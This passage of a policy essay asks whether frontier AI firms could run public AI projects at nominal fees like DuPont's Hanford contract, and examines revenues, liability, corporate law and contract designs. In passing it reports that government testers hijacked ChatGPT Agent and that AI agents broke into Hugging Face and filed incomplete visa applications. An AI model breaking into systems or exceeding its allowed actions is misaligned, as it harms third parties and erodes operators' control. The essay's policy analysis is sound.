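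The firms provide early access, technical information and staff time. The institutes provide specialists, including experts in weapons and cyberattacks, and report the weaknesses they find. In 2025, for example, OpenAI said that American testers had found a way to take control of ChatGPT Agent, a version of the assistant that can operate a computer. OpenAI said that the method worked in about half of the testers' attempts and that the company fixed the faults within one business day.

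A private security company would have charged for this useful help. A firm can also tell customers and legislators that government experts have examined its models. It therefore has good commercial reasons to take part, even when it expects no sale.

Testing comes closer than the one-dollar offers to the caution people might hope for from a contractor without profit, because its purpose is to find faults. But the firm continues its ordinary business during testing and later profits from the model as usual. The 2024 agreements were voluntary and gave the institute no power to delay a release if its testers found something serious.

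## Could a frontier AI firm run a public project for a nominal fee?

Google could run a public AI project for one dollar and hardly miss the fee. OpenAI and Anthropic could also give up a fee, but the work would divert researchers and chips from the products that bring in almost all their revenue. DuPont didn't have this problem at Hanford because it had no other customers for plutonium.

All three firms build what the industry calls frontier models, the most capable AI systems. A government could offer them several of the terms DuPont had in 1942, such as paying all their costs. But a contract could not give them DuPont's motives, or the profitable business elsewhere that let DuPont forgo a larger fee.

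### What the firms earn

DuPont made most of its money from chemicals, fibres and explosives, so Hanford was a sideline. Among frontier AI firms, Google is closest to that position. Its parent company, Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising and made a net profit of about $100 billion in 2024 and more in 2025. AI is becoming part of Google's search engine and office software, so its AI researchers are more central to the company than the Hanford engineers were to DuPont. Still, Google could lend some of them for years and stay profitable.

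Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to AI models and little else. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Its net loss for that half-year was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, mainly because notes that investors could convert into shares had risen in value. Its operating loss was $693 million.

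OpenAI is much further from making a profit than Anthropic. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic lost $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the same quarter. At the end of November, OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year, the same rate as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Axios, citing unnamed sources, had reported a rate of nearly $70 billion in September, which now looks too high.

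Some of these figures are more reliable than others, because auditors check companies' yearly results but normally not their half-year or quarterly ones. OpenAI's quarterly figures come from investor documents seen by The Wall Street Journal. The two firms also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes sales through cloud-computing companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales, as the Russian report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) points out.

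### The forgone fee and the forgone revenue

DuPont gave up perhaps $10 million before tax, or about 5 per cent of what it earned from 1942 to 1945. If an AI project cost a government $10 billion a year, and the firm running it turned down a fee at the Navy's wartime average rate of 2.84 per cent, the firm would give up $284 million a year.

| Firm | Compared with | What a $284 million fee amounts to |
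|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Net profit in 2024 (audited) | 0.3 per cent of the year's profit |
| Anthropic | Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (unaudited) | About a day and a half of revenue |
| OpenAI | Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (unaudited, from investor documents) | About two and a half days of revenue |

Tax would offset less of the loss than it did for DuPont, because the federal corporate tax rate is now only 21 per cent. Even so, any of the three firms could afford to take on a project without the $284 million.

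The larger cost would come from using scarce computing power on public work. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If it had moved a quarter of that capacity to a government project, and its sales had fallen by a quarter as a result, it would have lost about $4.1 billion of revenue and recovered $2.2 billion of costs from the government. The difference, about $1.8 billion, is more than Anthropic's adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion for the period, which leaves out some of its costs.

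This example probably overstates the loss, because Anthropic uses some of its computers for research rather than serving customers. Taking chips from research would cost it little at first, though it might fall behind its rivals later. The government could avoid much of the problem by buying the project its own chips, as the Army bought Hanford its uranium, so that the firm would have to spare only people.

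On a very large project, even a small percentage fee would be a large sum. In its proposal *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the research organisation Forethought expects the largest training run (the long computation that produces a model) to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. A fee of 2.84 per cent on that would be $28.4 billion, not far short of Anthropic's revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, as reported in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). At the rate of about 1 per cent that Los Alamos's operator now earns, the fee would be about $10 billion. However, most of the $1 trillion would go on chips and power stations, and a government that bought these directly would have no reason to pay a fee on them.

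### A product that everyone wants to buy

Plutonium had one buyer, whereas a frontier AI firm sells its models to many companies. Anthropic told investors that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had each brought it at least $100,000 in a year, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). A general-purpose model built at public expense could do the same jobs as the one these companies already pay for. The contractor would either be helping to create a competitor to its own product or hoping to sell the public model itself.

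Some AI work resembles plutonium production in that it has few private customers and a firm could do it without undercutting its own products. For example, a government might want a model for finding weaknesses in its own weapons systems, or a long programme of tests on whether AI agents obey their operators. A nominal fee is much more plausible for these jobs than for building the world's most capable general model.

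Ownership of the results raises a similar difficulty. DuPont gave up patents in a field it did not want to enter. An AI firm's most valuable property is usually secret information, such as the contents of a trained model or the methods used to train it. The firm would have to share some of these secrets with the project at the start, and its staff would learn new ones there. A contract could give the government every model the project produced, but the firm's researchers would still know which experiments had failed.

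The government could let the contractor use the project's methods in its own products, much as AT&T received a licence to use the patents from Sandia. This permission could be worth far more than the fee. If the project spent $2 billion on experiments that the firm would otherwise have paid for, the firm would gain up to $2 billion in addition to its one-dollar fee.

### Who would pay for an accident?

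DuPont insisted that the government bear every loss, but American officials are now telling AI firms the opposite. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump set up in October 2026 to coordinate AI policy. That month, Clayton said of AI agents that break into websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) explains that his group is also considering how to use existing liability laws against AI companies.

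Clayton was talking about the firms' own products, so a government could still promise more protection on a public project. A 1958 law, descended from the wartime act behind Roosevelt's contracting order, lets departments indemnify defence contractors against unusually hazardous risks. Whether officials would use it for an AI firm is a political question, because they would have to explain why taxpayers should cover the same kind of accident they expect the firm to pay for in its ordinary business.

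Frontier AI firms may need less protection than DuPont did. Hanford could have bankrupted DuPont, which earned about $50 million a year. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* puts its proceeds from selling shares in November at about $79.4 billion. If an accident did $10 billion of damage and the government paid 90 per cent, Anthropic could pay the remaining $1 billion. Having to pay that share would give it a reason to be careful, which DuPont's complete indemnity had removed.

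But Anthropic has already committed some of its cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the firm's filing, puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The worst accidents that people fear from advanced AI would cost more than any company or government could pay, so neither an indemnity nor a share of the damage would mean much in those cases.

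### Salaries, shares and the right to leave

DuPont's engineers kept their usual pay at Hanford, and an AI firm would demand the same for its staff. Congress caps how much of an employee's yearly pay a federal contractor can recover from the government. The cap was about $650,000 in 2024, but agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers they particularly need, as the Army did during the war.

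Losses on employees' shares are harder to reimburse than salaries. Employees at AI firms receive much of their pay in shares, which rise in value if the firm's commercial products do well. An engineer with $5 million in Anthropic shares would lose $500,000 if the price fell by a tenth because the company had sent its best people to work for the government. Repaying this loss would amount to paying the staff the profit that the firm had given up. At DuPont the shareholders gave up the profit while the engineers did the work, but at an AI firm many of the engineers are also shareholders.

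An AI firm could also negotiate a date for leaving, as DuPont did. But after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, the administration tried to stop the whole government from using Anthropic's products. A firm may therefore doubt that it could leave a national project without punishment, even if its contract allowed it to.

### What may directors give away?

Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are all Delaware corporations. Delaware law allows companies to make gifts for the public welfare, and to help the country in a war or other national emergency. It also lets them conduct any lawful business that their directors find to be "in aid of governmental authority". A contract to run a public laboratory would fit that description well.

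The directors still owe duties to their shareholders. Courts normally accept a decision by informed directors with no personal stake in it, as long as it has some rational connection to the company's interests. Gifts have to be reasonable in size. In 1969 a Delaware court upheld a large charitable donation, using as its guide the tax rule that then let companies deduct such gifts up to 5 per cent of their income. In 2010 a Delaware judge ruled against Craigslist's controlling owners, who had defended a measure against a minority shareholder by citing the classified-advertising site's public-service culture. He held that people who choose to run a business as an ordinary corporation must promote its value for all its shareholders.

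A one-dollar contract is easier to defend than a gift, because the government repays the costs and the directors can point to benefits such as experience and goodwill. Alphabet's directors could probably approve one for those reasons alone. Their decision would be harder to defend if they closed a profitable product line to free researchers for the work.

Unlike Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are public benefit corporations, which means that each names a public purpose in its founding documents. Directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of others affected by the company's conduct. The law protects them if they make an informed, disinterested choice that a person of sound judgment could approve. They could therefore justify a much larger sacrifice than Alphabet's directors could, without having to pretend that it would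 pay off later.

A public benefit corporation may give up profit for the public good, but it does not have to. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit, and only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. In a listed company, those suing must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A member of the public who thought that Anthropic should work for a dollar could not sue to make it do so.

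Control of the company may matter more than its legal form. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and its shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price that day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The new shareholders might dislike a contract without profit, but they could do little about it. By Mowshowitz's reading, the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. The founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the board of its business arm, and Google's founders hold about half the votes at Alphabet. A handful of people could commit any of these companies to a public project, much as nine members of DuPont's executive committee did in 1942.

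### Would refusing a fee repair a bad name?

The AI firms' reputational problem is at least as pressing as DuPont's was. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face. Anthropic's agents sent the State Department 20 incomplete visa applications during tests between May and August, according to a New York Times report that MeriTalk describes. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies, and advocacy groups have sued Anthropic and other developers, accusing them of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column, cites one September poll in which most respondents wanted an immediate halt to work on superintelligence and another in which 63 per cent thought the technology could destroy humanity.

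Refusing a fee would answer few of these complaints. DuPont's critics had accused it of making money from war, and a one-dollar fee answered that charge directly. OpenAI's critics mostly accuse it of building something dangerous, and since it lost $10.9 billion in three months, it has little need to prove that it is not profiteering. Working at cost would not reassure members of Congress who want to stop the work. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports.

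Giving up profit could answer one accusation, that AI firms want regulation to protect their own position. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. The historian Adam Tooze observes in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, a newspaper column arguing that AI is no new Manhattan Project, that such warnings immediately raised this suspicion. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has also warned companies against using safety to keep competitors out.

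A firm that offered to do its most advanced work for the public without profit would be much harder to accuse of this. But it would have to give up its lead over competitors, which its critics suspect is what it wants. If it turned down a fee but kept an exclusive right to sell the resulting model, it would confirm their suspicions.

The White House has offered the firms an easier way to look responsible. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on AI safety. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary promises. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors and make a committee of directors responsible for acting on the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns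 day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement.

None of these promises limits what the firms can earn. While the accord satisfies the President, a company has little political reason to offer more, but that could change. Clayton said in October that his group had set out a way to make sure the firms carry out the accord, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The group should report around the start of February 2027. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) adds that voluntary promises can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct. A firm that broke them might then find it harder to defend itself after an accident.

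Anthropic has promised more than the accord requires. On the day its shares began trading, Amodei said that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and that it "will not bend to either business or political pressure". Yet Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. The two are consistent if Anthropic means to delay a model it thinks unsafe but not to fall behind on purpose. A public project would show how much revenue Anthropic was willing to lose for safety.

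### What the proposals say about contractors

Forethought proposes that the United States and eight allies found an organisation to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The countries would ban anyone outside the project from training frontier models for AI research. The organisation would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI, and would own the models they produced. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes but could not choose the contractor alone, because that decision would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members.

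Forethought does not set a fee for the contractor. It expects companies to want the work because the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise attempt. Companies could also buy non-voting shares in the project and receive part of its profit.

A nominal fee would suit this plan poorly because the savings would go to the project's investors, rather than to taxpayers as they did when DuPont gave up its fee. If a contractor gave up $284 million and the project earned that much more profit, the United States would receive about $148 million of it and the other founders $43 million. Up to $65 million could go to later investors, who might include the contractor's competitors, since the draft treaty invites companies worth more than $1 trillion to join. A board would struggle to describe this as a public service. A firm could reasonably insist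 that the project first give up its own profit or spend it on a public purpose.

Forethought took the idea from Intelsat, the organisation that Western governments set up in 1964 to run a worldwide satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains how COMSAT, a private American company, managed the system for Intelsat's members. COMSAT raised $200 million by selling shares, half to telephone and telegraph companies and half to the public, and held competitions to choose the firms that built the satellites. The network reached every continent within five years.

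Intelsat shows that a major public project can succeed with contractors who expect to make money. The participating governments got what they wanted, and they were able to take COMSAT's job away under new agreements that took effect in 1973, with a transition lasting until 1979. But satellites were much less dangerous than the AI that Forethought has in mind, so Intelsat offers little evidence about whether profit would make contractors careless with a dangerous technology.

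Another proposal, *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, would pay participating AI firms with shares of the lab's revenue and long-term purchasing agreements. This is almost the reverse of a nominal fee, and it would reward haste. If a firm received 5 per cent of the revenue from a model that would earn $20 billion a year, each three-month delay for further testing would cost the firm $250 million. Under a fixed fee, the delay would not reduce its payment.

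Critics' objections to these projects have little to do with pay. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doubted that several governments could keep the technology from spreading. Forethought itself lists bureaucracy, weaker security and abuse of centralised power among the dangers. Using contractors would add to the security problem, because each contractor's staff would eventually take what they had learned back to their own company.

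Others reject the historical comparison itself. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, warns that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out that the government started the bomb project, ran it and understood the science, whereas private firms started the work on AI. This difference matters for the contract because Groves was asking DuPont to help with the government's project, while a government today would be asking a firm to hand over part of its own.

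Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, would have the state seize the AI companies without negotiation and give their owners "$20 and bus fare". That would be a nominal price for the companies, but the seizure would not show whether their owners were willing to serve, and it might drive away the researchers whose skill the government needed.

### Whose patriotism?

Groves could appeal to DuPont's patriotism because the country was at war. The United States is not fighting a comparable war now, but its politicians often describe AI as a race with China, and the Trump administration has compared its Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science, with the Manhattan Project. Several developers have committed $2.4 billion of computing power to the mission, according to Townhall. If they are giving it away, they are already bearing a cost more than eight times the $284 million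 fee in the example above. But they may be selling it at a discount or hoping for later business.

An executive who joined a public project to beat China would be under the same pressure to hurry that led Hanford's operators to dissolve fuel too early. Amodei has argued instead for taking more time, saying that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if the firms used it well. A project meant to provide that time would have to give executives a reason to join other than winning a race.

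A project shared by several states could not appeal to loyalty to a single nation. A British engineer at Google DeepMind in London might gladly work for Britain but be less willing to work for a project in which the United States held 52 per cent of the votes. Japanese shareholders in an American company would have no particular reason to give up money for Canada. The request would also be harder to make, because Truman could write to AT&T on behalf of the nation, while nine heads of government would have to agree on a letter and on who would honour its promises.

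On the other hand, a joint project might recruit some people whom a national one could not. Forethought suggests that foreign researchers may become nervous about helping to build AGI that would leave the United States completely dominant, and that even some of the best Americans may be reluctant to work for a government project. After the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI firms signed a letter urging the industry to slow down, according to Townhall. They were worried about the technology rather than any one country, so a joint project that promised more time for safety work might attract them.

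This would motivate the staff more than the company. AI researchers might persuade their employers to join a public project, as Lawrence did at the University of California, and the employers might agree mainly to keep their researchers.

### A firm lends a division at cost

The simplest design follows DuPont's contract. A company puts several hundred people into a separate subsidiary, the government owns the computers and the models, and accountants make sure the company recovers only its costs. Kellogg and AT&T used subsidiaries for their atomic work.

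Google is the only one of the three firms that could do this on a large scale without endangering itself, but accountants would still need to watch what it charged for computing. If the subsidiary rented Google's own cloud service at the commercial price, the company would earn its usual profit on the rent while claiming to work for a dollar. Federal rules generally require a contractor to charge transfers between its own divisions at cost, with exceptions for some commercial products and services. The contract would have to rule out these exceptions or require the government to buy the machines.

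OpenAI and Anthropic could lend smaller groups, such as specialists in security or in testing models for dangerous abilities. Even a small group can lead a laboratory, as AT&T's managers did at Sandia.

The subsidiary's staff would have nothing to sell, so they would feel commercial pressure only through their shares and their hopes of promotion. But the government would set the deadlines, and a contractor without a fee would be no more able than DuPont was to resist pressure to hurry. The contract could help by letting the firm's safety staff stop a training run and requiring the government to pay the full cost of the delay.

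### A nonprofit operates the project with borrowed staff

In the second design, a university or research institute runs the project and AI firms lend it staff. The operator would have no AI products to protect, and universities have often worked for governments without a fee. A joint project would benefit the most from this design, because no member state would have to trust another country's company. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, already hosts thousands of scientists employed by their home institutions.

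The operator might provide little supervision and resist the government's rules, as the University of California did at Los Alamos. A government choosing this design should keep the power to change the operator's procedures and check that the operator has enough of its own technical staff to overrule an expert on loan.

The borrowed staff would have divided interests, like Washington's wartime dollar-a-year men. A researcher on loan from OpenAI might have shares worth millions and a job waiting there. The project could make staff sell their shares, or keep them from returning to related work for a year. Each rule would reduce the conflict of interest but make recruitment harder.

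The project would need to pay the firms' staff properly, as DuPont learned when it lent engineers to Chicago. The project could reimburse each firm for its staff's usual salaries without adding a fee.

The operator would also need a model to start from. The firms hold the best ones, and building one from scratch could cost billions of dollars and leave the project years behind. Whoever supplied the first model would have a strong bargaining position, even if a charity employed all of the project's staff.

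### A firm gives up profit on the public work alone

The last design requires the least of a company, which would keep selling its products and do the government's work at cost. DuPont did this when it made plutonium for a fee of one dollar while making nylon and gunpowder for profit. Any of the three firms could probably accept this design soon, and their directors could defend it more easily than the other designs.

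The difficulty is deciding what the public work costs. A company usually trains one large model and adapts it for different customers. Suppose it spends $5 billion on the original model and $500 million adapting it for the government, which accounts for a fifth of the model's use.

| How the firm shares out the $5 billion | What the government pays |
|---|---|
| The government pays only for its own version | $0.5 billion |
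| The government also pays a fifth, in line with its use | $1.5 billion |
| The government also pays half | $3 billion |

Each method is a defensible way to charge "cost", but the lowest and highest bills differ by $2.5 billion. An ordinary fee of 2.84 per cent on $1.5 billion would be only about $43 million. If the government accepted a company's preferred method for charging shared costs, the company could give up its fee and still have the government finance much of its commercial research. The University of California's wartime surplus also came from charges for shared costs. To prevent this, the parties would have to agree on the formula before work began, and the firm would have to open its main accounts to government auditors.

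This design would also do nothing to slow the commercial race, which is the more dangerous part of the work. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A firm under that pressure might be careful with the government's model and rush its commercial one, even though both came from the same training run.

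A ban on outside frontier training, like the one in Forethought's plan, would remove that race. But the firm's commercial business would then depend on selling products built on the project's models, and it would again lose money with every month of further testing. Forethought's draft treaty would partly remedy this by having the member governments vote on when to deploy a model, but they would still rely on the contractor's engineers to tell them whether it was ready.
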